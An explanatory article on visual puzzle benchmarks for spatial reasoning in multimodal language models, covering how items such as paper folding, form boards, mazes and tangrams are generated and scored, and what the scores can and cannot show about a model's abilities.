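# Visual puzzle benchmarks for spatial reasoning in multimodal language models: how they are built, how they are scored and what they show

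## What a visual puzzle benchmark is and where the puzzles come from

A visual puzzle benchmark is a collection of picture puzzles with known answers, used to measure an ability of AI models. The ability is usually spatial, such as working out which pieces fill a shape or where the holes in a folded sheet will be when it is unfolded. Like any benchmark, it has a fixed scoring rule so that researchers can compare models. Most of the models tested are multimodal language models, which accept both images and text and answer in text.

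Visual puzzles, such as finding the holes in a folded sheet of paper, matter because of what researchers infer from the scores, not because anyone needs a computer to solve them. For example, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, suggest that brittle spatial reasoning in robots may stem from the weaknesses that their puzzles expose. Getting from puzzle scores to that conclusion takes several steps, and each rests on assumptions that can fail.

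### One item, from picture to score

Take a square sheet 8 centimetres wide. Fold the left half over onto the right half, then fold the top half down onto the bottom half. This makes a 4-centimetre square four layers thick. Punch one hole through all the layers, 1 centimetre from the right edge and 3 centimetres up from the bottom edge, then unfold the sheet. Where are the holes?

The solver undoes the folds in reverse order. Opening the top half mirrors the hole across the horizontal crease, 4 centimetres up, so a second hole appears 5 centimetres up. Opening the left half mirrors both holes across the vertical crease, adding two more 1 centimetre from the left edge, for a total of four.

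In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) present puzzles like this one to models, each as a single image. The top row shows the folds in order, then the punch. The bottom row shows five unfolded sheets labeled A to E, one of which is correct. In the accompanying text, the researchers explain the rules, advise the model to unfold the sheet mentally step by step, and ask for the answer in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read, with one letter in a single field called "answer".

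The model writes out any reasoning, then puts a letter in the answer field. A script compares that letter with the stored answer. A match earns one point and anything else earns zero, even if the model undid the last fold correctly and got the one before it wrong. Zeller and colleagues made 30 such puzzles for each of five difficulty levels, so each puzzle changes the score for its level by a little over 3 percentage points.

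An item is a puzzle together with its question and its accepted answer. Some items have several accepted answers, since there may be more than one way to, for example, get a car out of a crowded parking lot. The four wrong sheets are distractors, which are wrong options or unneeded pieces that a test-maker includes so that guessing or a superficial match will fail. The distractors would be weak if only one of the five sheets had four holes, because a solver could pick it by counting the layers, without working out where the holes go. A better distractor also has four holes, but its left-hand pair is 3 centimetres in from the edge instead of 1. The pair would land at 3 centimetres if the left half slid back across the table instead of swinging over.

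Zeller and colleagues make all of their puzzles with a generator, a program that produces new items of a given kind and difficulty along with their solutions. For the paper puzzle, it picks a random sequence of folds and a random place to punch, and tracks the resulting holes through the folding. Then it makes wrong patterns with a similar number and arrangement of holes, each of which must differ from the right pattern by at least one hole that lies beyond a minimum distance. It also draws the half-opened sheets in between. The main advantage of a generator is that it can keep producing new items. The printed paper folding test has only twenty, and Huang and colleagues point out that future models could simply learn the finite set of items in the tests psychologists printed for people.

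### How a model takes in the picture

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that are each represented as a vector (a long list of numbers). To add a picture to that sequence, a separate network typically cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. *Mogao* (2025) contrasts two ways of combining images with text. The Emu series of models puts the image vectors in one sequence with the word vectors. Chameleon, a model from Meta, instead uses discrete visual tokens, which come from a fixed set, much as words come from a vocabulary.

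Either way, the model receives a long sequence of vectors, and no entry in it is a plain statement such as "hole, 1 centimetre from the edge". The model has to work out the hole's position from the vectors, and may get this slightly wrong before any unfolding begins. After that it can work only in text. It can describe the half-opened sheet, give coordinates or, as Zeller and colleagues note, sketch the sheet in keyboard characters, but it can't make a new picture and look at it unless someone gives it drawing tools.

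A unified multimodal model can also generate images as it reasons. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts these models by how they make the image. Some produce image tokens one after another, as they do words. Some run text and images through the same network but make the image by diffusion, which starts from visual noise and removes the noise over many steps. Others connect a model that reads text and images to a separate diffusion model, which generates the image from the first model's internal state. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) adds a family that uses diffusion throughout. These models make sharp images but are slower and weaker at step-by-step reasoning.

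For the paper puzzle, Zeller and colleagues ask unified models, which can produce both text and images, to generate an image after each unfolding and then pick the sheet that matches. The score depends only on the letter of the chosen sheet, not on the images. MentisOculi was built largely to test whether drawing helps a model reason. If it does, a unified model should outperform a related model that can only produce text.

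### Puzzles made for people

Paper-folding puzzles are much older than multimodal language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had a version called Punched Holes, in which people drew the answer themselves. *Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors* (French, Ekstrom and Price, 1963) describes a multiple-choice successor, the Paper Folding Test, with two or three folds per problem and three minutes for each set of ten. The manual also includes the Form Board Test, which descends from another of Thurstone's tests. It shows a person the outline of a figure and five shaded pieces, and the person must choose the pieces that would fill the outline.

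The form board and paper folding tests both belong to a kit from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation in Princeton. The kit goes back to a 1951 conference there. Psychologists were publishing long lists of mental "factors", but two studies often had no tests in common, so nobody could say objectively whether a factor in one was the same as a factor in the other. The kit supplied common tests. The first edition, in 1954, covered 16 factors. Benchmark builders now cite the 1976 edition by Ruth Ekstrom, Harry Harman and colleagues. ETS's *Kit of Factor-Referenced Cognitive Tests (1976 Edition)* lists 72 tests for 23 factors, with form board and paper folding under "visualization" alongside a third test about folding flat patterns into solids.

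A factor, in this sense, is an ability that psychologists infer from the way test scores go together across people. Suppose that people who do well at paper folding also tend to do well at the form board, while neither score has much to do with vocabulary. A simple explanation is that the two spatial tests draw on something that vocabulary tests don't. The usual model puts this as an equation for each test:

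score = a × f + e

Here f is a person's standing on the hidden factor, e is everything specific to that test, including luck, and a is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on the factor. If scores are on a standard scale and the e terms are unrelated to f and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56, and a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.1 should correlate with the first test at only 0.08. In factor analysis, the psychologist starts with the correlations and looks for a small number of factors, with loadings, that would produce them.

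Factor analysis doesn't name the factors it finds, so "visualization" is an interpretation of what the tests seem to share. French and colleagues defined this factor as the ability to "manipulate or transform the image of spatial patterns". They also warned, as benchmark papers rarely do, that they spoke of abilities only for convenience, because their project had found no evidence for or against treating factors as abilities.

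The best-known evidence that people rotate images in their heads comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971), in which eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed an object made of ten cubes, joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape at different angles, and in the other half, one was a mirror image of the other. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different" as fast as they could without making mistakes, and they got about 97% right.

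People took about one second to recognize a matching pair when the two objects had the same orientation. The time rose linearly to between four and six seconds when the orientations differed by 180 degrees, a rate of roughly 60 degrees per second. The times were about the same whether the object turned in the plane of the page or in depth, which suggests that people were turning solid objects in their minds rather than comparing the flat drawings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result raised difficulties, though perhaps not fatal ones, for the view of the mind as a digital computer.

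Shepard and Metzler also guarded against shortcuts. They used mirror images for the "different" pairs so that nobody could answer by spotting a distinctive feature on one object instead of rotating it. Present-day puzzle-makers have the same worry, but they generally lack a measure like Shepard and Metzler's response times, which rose in a straight line with the angle of rotation. Right and wrong answers show whether a model reached the solution, but not how.

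Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, VisFactor, by digitising 20 of the 72 tests in the old ETS kit. For MentisOculi, Zeller and colleagues took the form board and paper folding from the same kit, building on VisFactor's code, and added hinged chains, sliding tiles and the parking lot. The ETS instructions for the form board suggested that people sketch how the pieces fit, but the short version that Huang and colleagues wrote for models leaves this out. Paper folding no longer has a time limit, and in MentisOculi it runs from one fold to five.

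A larger change is that the test-taker is now a language model. The correlations behind "visualization" come from people, mostly school and college students, and describe how people differ from one another. Scores on the same tests may not correlate for language models, which may succeed or fail for quite different reasons.

### From a score to an ability

Psychologists distinguish a test score from the construct, which is what the test is supposed to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. It applies to a particular interpretation of the score, so the same test can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

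Their own example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, and researchers can compare the two readings by checking what else each one predicts. High scorers should seem tense to their friends if the test measures anxiety, while scores should correlate with career aims and perhaps social class if it measures ambition. Each result that fits the anxiety reading and counts against the ambition reading makes the anxiety reading more credible.

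AI researchers have since adopted this idea. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct in this sense, something that can't be measured directly the way height can. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

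For the puzzles, the reasoning from "this model scores well" to "this model has the ability" needs three premises:

1. The items call for the ability.
2. The scoring records success correctly.
3. There is no easier way to succeed.

All three can fail, even for something as simple as the 8-centimetre sheet. Finding its holes took two subtractions, 8 − 3 = 5 and 8 − 7 = 1, so a model can solve the item by reading the positions off the picture and subtracting, without imagining any motion. That is a good method if the construct is working out what a series of folds does, but not if it is mental imagery, which the item doesn't require. Zeller and colleagues want to test mental imagery, so they prefer shapes and positions that are hard to describe in a short text.

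Scoring can also go wrong when a model gives the right letter in a form that the script can't read, or finds a valid solution that differs from the stored one. People, too, find easier ways to answer test items. Cronbach and Meehl cite a study of the spatial tests in Thurstone's battery of "primary mental abilities", where part of the variation in scores came from a habit of marking many figures as similar. They mention a Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. The Navy case is similar to the subtraction problem, and someone found it by looking at how people were solving the items.

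A low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if nothing else caused the failure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a mathematics test. If students often misread the questions, a low score can't be taken to mean that they are weak at mathematics. Models can misread pictures too. When Zeller and colleagues gave the paper puzzle to Veo 3.1, a Google model that answers by generating video, one of its mistakes was to treat the entire image as a single sheet of paper.

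## What "spatial reasoning" means in these tests

Benchmark builders use "spatial reasoning" to mean at least five different abilities, and a model could be good at one and very bad at another. A puzzle score can therefore support a claim about a model's ability only if the claim says which one.

### Five abilities under one name

Perceiving shapes and positions means identifying what is in a picture and where it is. The Identical Pictures test in VisFactor requires little else, since the solver only decides whether two images show the same object. In the 2026 version of VisFactor, Huang and colleagues report that university students scored 91.7% on this test, while GPT-5.5, the best of the 39 models overall, scored 39.6%.

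Mental rotation means turning a whole object in the mind without changing its shape. Shepard and Metzler's armlike figures built from cubes require it, as does the cube comparison test in the old ETS kit, where a person sees two cubes with a character on each visible face and decides whether they could be the same cube.

Spatial visualization means imagining objects as they move, fold or combine over several steps. Paper folding is the standard puzzle. It differs from rotation because the parts move relative to each other. The cubes in a rotating figure keep the same arrangement, whereas folding a sheet puts points that were far apart on top of each other.

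Planning under geometric constraints means finding a series of moves that reaches a goal when the shapes and positions of objects limit which moves are possible. The parking-lot puzzle calls for this more than paper folding does, because the solver has to find the moves, and each one changes which cars can move next. The paper-folding picture shows every fold, so the solver only has to undo them.

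Mental imagery means forming a picture-like representation and altering it while reasoning. The hinged chains in MentisOculi are a good candidate for a task solved this way, because their pieces are polygons that are tedious to describe in words. Imagery is a different sort of thing from planning or perception, since the term describes how a solver works rather than what it gets done. "Mental rotation" is ambiguous, because psychologists use it for both a kind of test and the mental process people supposedly use to pass it.

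Most puzzles call for more than one of these abilities. *11PLUS-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark built from spatial aptitude tests for children of about eleven and over, tries to separate them within each item. Three experts counted the components in each pattern to measure how hard it is to perceive, and labeled each step of the solution as pattern matching, spatial relation analysis, spatial manipulation or logical deduction. Across 14 models from 2025 and earlier, correct answers depended more on low-level factors such as image resolution, whereas people's answers depended mainly on how complex the abstract pattern was. The same item can therefore test mainly perception in models but mainly reasoning in people.

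### Where the lists of abilities disagree

Benchmarks divide these abilities differently. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) divides spatial visualization into four parts, with three tasks for each. The parts are rotation, folding, "penetration" (imagining the inside of a solid from its outside, as in predicting a cross-section) and "animation" (imagining how the parts of a system move, as with connected gears). *11PLUS-BENCH* covers spatial relation and orientation, spatial visualization, and flexibility of closure. VisFactor follows the ETS kit, and its spatial group has three factors, which are spatial relations, spatial scanning (finding a route through a cluttered picture) and visualization.

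The lists look more alike than they are, because the same word can refer to different abilities.

| Term | SpatialViz-Bench | 11PLUS-BENCH | VisFactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | No separate category | Distance, direction and position of objects | Rotating whole objects in the mind |
| Visualization | Rotation, folding, penetration, animation | Any mental manipulation, including rotation | Folding or rearranging parts, without simple rotation |
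| Flexibility of closure | Not covered | Completing an incomplete pattern | Finding a figure hidden in a distracting background |
| Memory | Part of solving visualization tasks | Left out as a poor fit for models | Two factors, visual and associative |

The disagreement over rotation matters most. A model that rotates objects well but can't fold paper would get a middling visualization score from SpatialViz-Bench and a low one from VisFactor. Wang and colleagues are not entirely consistent, since they cite mental rotation as a factor alongside visualization, then make it a part of visualization. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use the term "visualization". It sorts tasks into abstraction, relation and transformation, and puts rotation, paper folding and shape composition under transformation.

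Psychologists have never agreed on a list of spatial abilities either. David Lohman's 1979 reanalysis of earlier studies found three main spatial factors: relations, orientation and visualization. John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis found five, including perceptual speed and two kinds of "closure".

Whichever list is right for people, it may not fit models. If "mental animation" were a single ability in a model, its scores on the animation tasks should be roughly similar, allowing for difficulty. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% at predicting how arrows move and 35% at predicting where blocks end up under gravity, while people scored 90% and 87.5%. One possible reason is that an arrow's position and heading can be described in a few words. Similar gaps appear in newer models and other categories. In VisFactor, GPT-5.5 scored 0% on one of the two spatial scanning tests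 and 87.5% on the other. Students also found the first harder, but they scored 55% on it and 96.7% on the second. A claim about "paper folding with up to five folds" is therefore much safer than a claim about "visualization", and a category average can suggest a uniform skill that the model doesn't have.

### Reasoning about an image and reasoning with one

MentisOculi is meant to test reasoning *with* mental imagery, in which the solver maintains its own visual representation and changes it as it reasons. Zeller and colleagues argue that most benchmarks that claim to test visual reasoning instead test reasoning *about* visual information, in which a model extracts facts from a picture and reasons from them by any method.

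A solver who finds the holes in the folded sheet by subtraction is reasoning about the image. A solver who pictures the half-opened sheet, notes where the holes are and then pictures the next unfolding is also reasoning with an image. A text-only model could in principle do this too, by keeping the representation in its internal state instead of drawing it.

MentisOculi has five tasks:

- In the form board, the solver picks the pieces that cover a silhouette with no gaps or overlaps.
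- In hinge folding, the solver chooses how far to turn each hinge in a chain of polygons, in steps of 90 degrees, so that the chain fills a silhouette.
- In paper folding, the solver picks the unfolded sheet with the holes in the right places.
- In Rush Hour, the solver moves other vehicles forward or backward until a red one can leave a crowded parking lot.
- In the sliding puzzle, the solver moves the empty space around a scrambled photograph until the picture is whole again.

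Zeller and colleagues chose these tasks to meet six criteria:

1. *Visual nature.* The problem depends on spatial relations, geometric constraints or changes to objects, rather than general knowledge or symbolic logic.
2. *High information density.* A short text can't replace the picture. This rules out grid worlds, where "Piece A is at (0, 1)" is a full description, and favours complex shapes, off-grid movement and fine detail.
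3. *Sequential manipulation.* The solver has to update the picture repeatedly, and each step depends on the result of the one before.
4. *Procedural generation.* A generator supplies the items, each with its solution and a picture of every step.
5. *Graded difficulty.* Some setting, such as the number of steps, makes the puzzle harder, so that researchers can find where models break down and add harder items later.
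6. *Feasibility for image generators.* The pictures are flat, with no hidden parts or ambiguous depth, and their details stay legible at ordinary resolutions.

MentisOculi differs from its predecessors mainly on the second criterion, visual nature. Zeller and colleagues fault STARE, an earlier benchmark of visual simulation, for grid layouts that a model can trivially copy into text. Zebra-CoT and MIRA fail this criterion because they rely on prior knowledge.

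High information density partly conflicts with procedural generation. A program that makes a parking lot has to store the exact position, size and angle of every car, so a complete text description always exists. Designers can only make that description long and awkward. Zeller and colleagues wrote one for Rush Hour, with coordinates for every vehicle, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved the puzzle from the text about as well as people do from the picture.

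The sliding puzzle fits the term "spatial reasoning" least well. The solver has to see how pieces of a photograph join to work out where each tile belongs. But because the tiles sit on a grid, a model that has numbered them no longer needs the picture, and the rest is a search over arrangements of numbers. The Rush Hour puzzles place cars at arbitrary angles and positions to prevent this.

The sixth criterion also narrows what MentisOculi tests. Because the pictures must be flat, it has no tasks like Shepard and Metzler's cube arms or the cross-sections in SpatialViz-Bench. A high score would be evidence about imagery in two dimensions, but the model might still be unable to picture the back of a solid object.

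### A maze solved in text

Grid mazes show what happens without the second criterion. Take a maze of three rows and three columns, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. There are walls in the centre square and the top right square. Written as text, this is:

S . #

. # .

. . G

A program can solve the puzzle by breadth-first search, which lists every square one step from the start, then every new square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The top middle and middle left squares are one step from the start. The top middle is a dead end, so the only new square two steps away is the bottom left. The bottom middle is three steps away and the goal is four. The program finds the answer, down, down, right, right, without processing an image.

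*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduces MazeBench, in which models see mazes drawn as pixel art and must give the exact shortest path or recognise that there is none. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 mazes in the main set with a medium reasoning budget, but only 15 with reasoning turned off. In their written reasoning, the models typically copied the picture into a text grid, then worked through paths square by square, even when the instructions told them not to build a grid or search it.

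Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model computes, but an experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. When Rodríguez Salgado supplied the correct text grid, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90% of the mazes, up from 31%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80%, up from 6%. Most of the models' failures came from misreading the picture, since they could usually solve the maze from text.

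Whether GPT-5.5 reasoned spatially depends on the definition. If spatial reasoning means planning under geometric constraints, it did, because it found a series of moves that reached the goal within the limits set by the walls. If the term means mental imagery, there is no sign that it did. The field has no settled answer. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey, treats mazes as one planning task, whether the maze is given as an image, as text characters or as both. On that usage, a model can do "maze navigation planning" without seeing an image of one.

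### People who solve the puzzles without mental pictures

Around 1–4% of people have aphantasia, meaning little or no voluntary visual imagery. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire in which they picture things such as a rising sun and rate how vivid the image is. If the classic spatial tests required visual imagery, these people should do badly on them.

Pounder and colleagues found that people with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery, were about as accurate as others at mental rotation, though those who reported no imagery at all were slower. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* found that, across studies, people with aphantasia were as accurate as controls or more so, but took longer to respond.

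Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia tended to report analytic strategies, using logical criteria instead of turning the object in their minds. Yet their response times still rose linearly with the angle of rotation, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. If the reports are accurate, the linear rise is weaker evidence for whole-object rotation than it seemed.

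MX, a man who suddenly lost the ability to picture faces and scenes, matched ten controls for accuracy on a rotation test. But *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that his response times barely changed from 40 to 160 degrees, and that he described comparing the angles between the objects. On a test with rotated letters, his response times looked normal, and his brain activity included an electrical signal associated with mental rotation. He may have used different methods for the two tests.

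The evidence on paper folding is less direct. *Unsupervised clustering reveals spatial and verbal cognitive profiles in aphantasia* compared 45 people with aphantasia and 51 controls on a 30-question test of rotation, orientation and visualization, and the analysis favoured no difference between the groups. Scores on this test correlate with scores on the Paper Folding Test, but that doesn't show that people with aphantasia do as well as others on paper folding. The sample may also be unusual, because only 96 of the 1,200 people who opened the study's link completed it. Even so, the result is some evidence against the common description of paper folding as a test of mental imagery, found, for example, in *Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data including real-world tasks*.

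Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, separates visual-object imagery, which is rich in colour, brightness and detail, from spatial imagery, which is schematic and might be as much like touch as like sight. He proposes that most people with aphantasia lack only visual-object imagery. This would explain why their pupils, unlike other people's, don't react to imagined brightness, even though they do well on spatial tests and report normal spatial imagery on questionnaires that cover it. Phillips also cites a study in which paper folding scores rose with people's reported spatial imagery and fell with their reported object imagery.

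If Phillips is right, someone who passes a paper folding test without mental pictures may still be using imagery. Similarly, a model that kept an accurate layout of creases and holes in its internal state, with nothing resembling pixels, might have the kind of imagery the puzzle draws on. The pictures a model generates would then be a poor guide to whether it has that imagery.

### Result or process

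The mazes and the people with aphantasia both raise the question of whether "spatial reasoning" means getting the right result, such as putting the holes in the right place, or reaching that result in a particular way.

One argument for judging models by their results is that psychologists judge people this way. They infer spatial factors from test scores, which people reach in different ways. *Mental Rotation*, a study of children's eye movements, lists three ways to do a rotation test: turning the whole shape, comparing it feature by feature, or mixing the two. Nobody concludes that a child who compares features has no spatial ability, so holding a model to a stricter standard needs some justification. Results are also what most users care about, since a robot that puts a part in the right place has done its job whether it used an image of the part or calculated coordinates.

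The argument for considering how a model solves a puzzle is that a claim about its ability is partly a prediction about new tasks, and the method affects which predictions hold. Searching a text grid works when the scene fits on a grid, and the search gets longer as the grid grows. On ten harder mazes of 20 by 20 squares, Rodríguez Salgado found that GPT-5.5 ran into its token limit and solved only four. A larger token budget would allow longer searches, but it wouldn't help with a scene that the model can't copy into text accurately.

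Some claims are about the process itself. Zeller and colleagues want to know whether mental imagery helps models reason, and a correct answer doesn't show whether a model used imagery. They test this indirectly, by designing puzzles that should be laborious to solve by other methods and then scoring only the answers. The Rush Hour transcription shows the limits of that approach. Two models could do the geometry once they had the coordinates, so a model that learned to read coordinates accurately from the picture might score well without imagery.

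For claims about usefulness, it is better to define spatial reasoning by the result, as long as the claim is limited to the range of puzzles the model can solve. To show that a model has mental imagery, researchers would need more than a score. They would have to vary something that makes one method harder without affecting the other. They could lengthen a puzzle's text description while keeping the number of steps the same. A solver working through text should slow down or fail as the description grows, while a solver using imagery should be less affected. Shepard and Metzler did something similar when they varied the angle between two objects, but results from people with aphantasia suggest that even a clean pattern can have more than one explanation.

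## Assembling shapes and folding hinged chains

In two of the MentisOculi tasks, the form board and hinge folding, the solver fills an outline with rigid pieces. The pieces are loose in the form board and joined in a chain in hinge folding. Other benchmarks use tangrams and jigsaws, which are similar. A designer can generate any of these puzzles by starting from a finished arrangement and taking it apart. This guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is the only one or that the solver has to fit shapes together to find it.

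### Choosing pieces to fill an outline

To make a form board item, Zeller and colleagues use a program that cuts a shape into target pieces, no two of them alike. The program then makes distractors by subdividing target pieces. It ensures that each distractor's area differs clearly from that of every target piece, so no distractor can stand in for a target piece.

The picture shows the outline on the left and five coloured pieces, A to E, on the right. The pieces are already the right size and orientation, so the solver only has to slide them into place. The answer is a list of letters such as "A C E". Five pieces allow 31 possible selections (2⁵ − 1), so a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

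The level is the number of pieces in the solution, from one to five. At level 1 the right piece has the same outline as the target, so the solver only needs to spot two identical shapes. This may be why the form board is the only MentisOculi task on which models other than Gemini 3 reliably beat chance at level 1. If the picture always shows five pieces, level 5 puzzles have no distractors and the answer is always all five letters. A model that always gave this answer would get full marks at level 5 and zero at the other levels. The tested models evidently didn't do this, since none of them beat chance at level 5.

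A different worry applies at levels 2 to 4. Suppose the outline covers 24 squares of grid paper, and the pieces have these (invented) areas:

| Piece | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area in squares | 10 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

A, B and C are the target pieces, D is a fragment of A, and E is a fragment of B. All five areas differ, as the generator requires. Of the 31 possible selections, only A, B and C have areas that add up to 24, so a solver that can measure and add areas but can't fit shapes together would still get the item right.

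It would have to measure area accurately. Pieces A, B and E total 23 squares and A, B and D total 25, so an error of half a square in the total, about 2%, could lead to the wrong choice. Few people could do this by eye. A model with a coding tool could write a short program to do it by counting pixels, because each piece has its own colour, but Zeller and colleagues tried coding tools only on the parking-lot puzzle.

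A designer could block the strategy by choosing distractors that give other selections the same total area. If D were a 9-square fragment of A, then A, D and E would also come to 24, and a solver that adds areas would have to guess. Giving D the same area as B but a different shape would also work. But that would break the generator's rule about areas, which is an easy way to ensure that the distractors don't fit but leaves area as a clue. Without the rule, the designer would need another way to prove that they don't fit.

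Nobody has shown that any model solves MentisOculi's form board by adding areas, but it is worth checking whether the items allow it. A simple script that uses only the areas could go through all the items and count how often only one selection of fragments has the same total area as the outline. It could also flag items that may have more than one correct answer. If D and E were the two halves of B, for example, then A, C, D and E would fill the outline just as well as A, B and C, and a scoring script that accepts one stored answer would mark the other wrong. A rule about the areas of single fragments doesn't prevent this.

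The form board is hard for people too. On the VisFactor version, Huang and colleagues report scores of 58.3% for university students and 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A middling model score on this puzzle is therefore closer to human performance than the same score on an easier task, such as spotting identical pictures.

*PolyComp* (Patel, 2026) uses a three-dimensional task similar to the form board. Each problem shows two views of a solid built from equal cubes, followed by four options. Each option shows a pair of smaller solids, and only one pair can join to make the target. A program makes the wrong options from the right pair, either by moving one cube or by replacing a solid with its mirror image. All four options have the same number of cubes, which blocks the adding strategy. The program then tries all 24 orientations of each solid in every position where it could fit, and so confirms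 that exactly one option works without relying on a rule about size.

In tests from July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0%, Claude Fable 5 39.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The scores are low partly because Patel tested GPT-5.5 on 168 candidate problems and kept only the 100 it missed and the 20 it solved most slowly. They therefore don't measure how often a model would solve a typical problem of this kind. Patel didn't test people.

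Other clues also remain when cube counts are equal. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 81.0% of the problems made by splitting a block and 74.5% of those modelled on joinery, but only 34.4% of those based on rectangular loops. Patel tentatively suggests that the first two kinds are easier because they start from a plain rectangular block, which can reveal that an option is wrong. A solver can reject a pair of solids that lacks a corner, or one that is longer than the block, without working out how the pieces join.

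### Tangrams with exact coordinates

A tangram avoids the area problem in another way, because every solution uses the same seven pieces. If each of the two small triangles has an area of 1, the medium triangle, the square and the parallelogram have 2 each, and the two large triangles have 4 each. The total is 16 for every outline, so a solver learns nothing by adding areas.

Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took the outlines for *TangramPuzzle* from KiloGram, an existing collection of tangram figures. They removed figures with holes or disconnected pieces and had annotators rebuild the rest in a drawing tool that snaps corners together. A program then shifted each figure to touch both axes and stored the coordinates of every corner as exact expressions, such as √2 instead of 1.414. This gave 668 figures, with two questions for each.

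In the easier question, the model receives the coordinates of all seven placed pieces as text and must choose which of four silhouettes they form. Gemini 3 Pro answered 98.65% of these correctly, GPT-5.2 77.54%, Qwen3-VL-32B 73.05% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51.20%. The other five models scored between 22% and 38%, and random guessing would score about 25%.

Liu and colleagues argue that superficial matching can't be enough to answer this question because many models do badly, but it may be enough for the models that do well. The three wrong silhouettes are random figures from the rest of the dataset, so they may differ a lot from the right one in width and height. Because every figure starts at zero on both axes, its largest x-coordinate is its width and its largest y-coordinate is its height. A solver who finds that the figure is 6 units wide and 3 tall can discard every silhouette that is taller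 than it is wide, without putting any pieces together. *MentalBlackboard* (2026), a paper-folding benchmark, drops answer options partly because they allow this kind of elimination.

Wrong options that look more like the correct answer would be harder to eliminate. The *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), which covers ten kinds of visual puzzle, creates each wrong option by altering the correct solution to break exactly one rule. For a tangram, this might mean moving one small triangle to a different edge while keeping the figure's width and height.

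In the harder, reverse question, the model gets a silhouette with labelled corners, a text list of those corners, and the seven pieces, and must write out the final coordinates of every piece. An outline may have several solutions, so a program checks the properties of the answer instead of comparing it with a stored one. It confirms that the output is readable, that each piece has kept its shape, that no two pieces overlap, and that the pieces form one connected figure, then compares the figure's outline with the silhouette.

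In the main text, Liu and colleagues describe a program that checks whether a piece has changed shape by comparing its area, its perimeter and the distances between all pairs of corners, but an appendix mentions only area and perimeter. Checking only those two would let some deformed pieces through. If the small triangles have legs of length 1, the parallelogram has sides of 1 and √2, an area of 1 and a perimeter of about 4.83. A rectangle of roughly 1.88 by 0.53 has the same area and perimeter, so only the distances between corners would distinguish the two.

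The program compares outlines using two measures. Intersection over union is the area the two figures share divided by the total area they cover together. If a model's assembly covers 15 of the outline's 16 units and spills over by 1, the result is 15/17, or 88%. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between a point on one boundary and the nearest point on the other, so a single stray corner can increase it even when the area barely changes.

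Neither measure accounts for the shapes of the pieces, so seven wrongly shaped pieces could fill an outline perfectly. The models' answers tended toward this error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's assemblies overlapped the target by 61.61% on average, but 98.20% of them contained a deformed piece and none was a valid solution. GPT-5.2 also solved none. Gemini 3 Pro solved 21.56%, with an average overlap of 85.93%. Scoring only the overlap would have put these models much closer together. Three human experts solved 72.67% on average, with scores from 46% to 100%. When they failed, they usually left the puzzle unsolved instead of deforming the pieces.

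Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same 668 figures fell from 98.65% to 21.56% when it had to build the answer instead of choosing one. Some of that drop may not reflect spatial ability, because building the answer also requires exact arithmetic with square roots and a long, strictly formatted output.

Liu and colleagues tried to separate these demands. In one variant, the model gives only a rotation, a shift and an optional reflection for each piece, and a program calculates the corners. No piece can change shape this way, yet Gemini 3 Pro's success rate dropped to 3.59%. They take this as evidence that the format isn't the main obstacle. But the shorter format may be harder because the model has to work out where each piece ends up before it can check whether two pieces share an edge, which it can check directly when it writes out the corners.

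Another variant removes the picture and keeps the list of corners. Gemini 3 Pro then solved 12.28%, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign that the silhouette helps. Part of the drop came from format errors, which rose from 8.83% to 28.14% of outputs. Among readable answers, the success rate fell from about 24% to 17%, so the picture probably does help, but by less than the overall figures suggest. Removing the list and keeping the picture with its labelled corners made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 22.75%.

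### Jigsaws with interlocking pieces

When a benchmark cuts a photograph into rectangles, pieces from plain areas such as blue sky may be interchangeable, but the scoring accepts only one arrangement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *JigShape* by using interlocking pieces. For each edge between two pieces, a program randomly gives one piece a semicircular tab and the other a matching blank. The puzzle's outer edges stay flat. The model sees all the pieces at once, upright but shuffled and numbered, and gives a row and column for each. The grids are 4×4, 8×8, 12×12 and 16×16.

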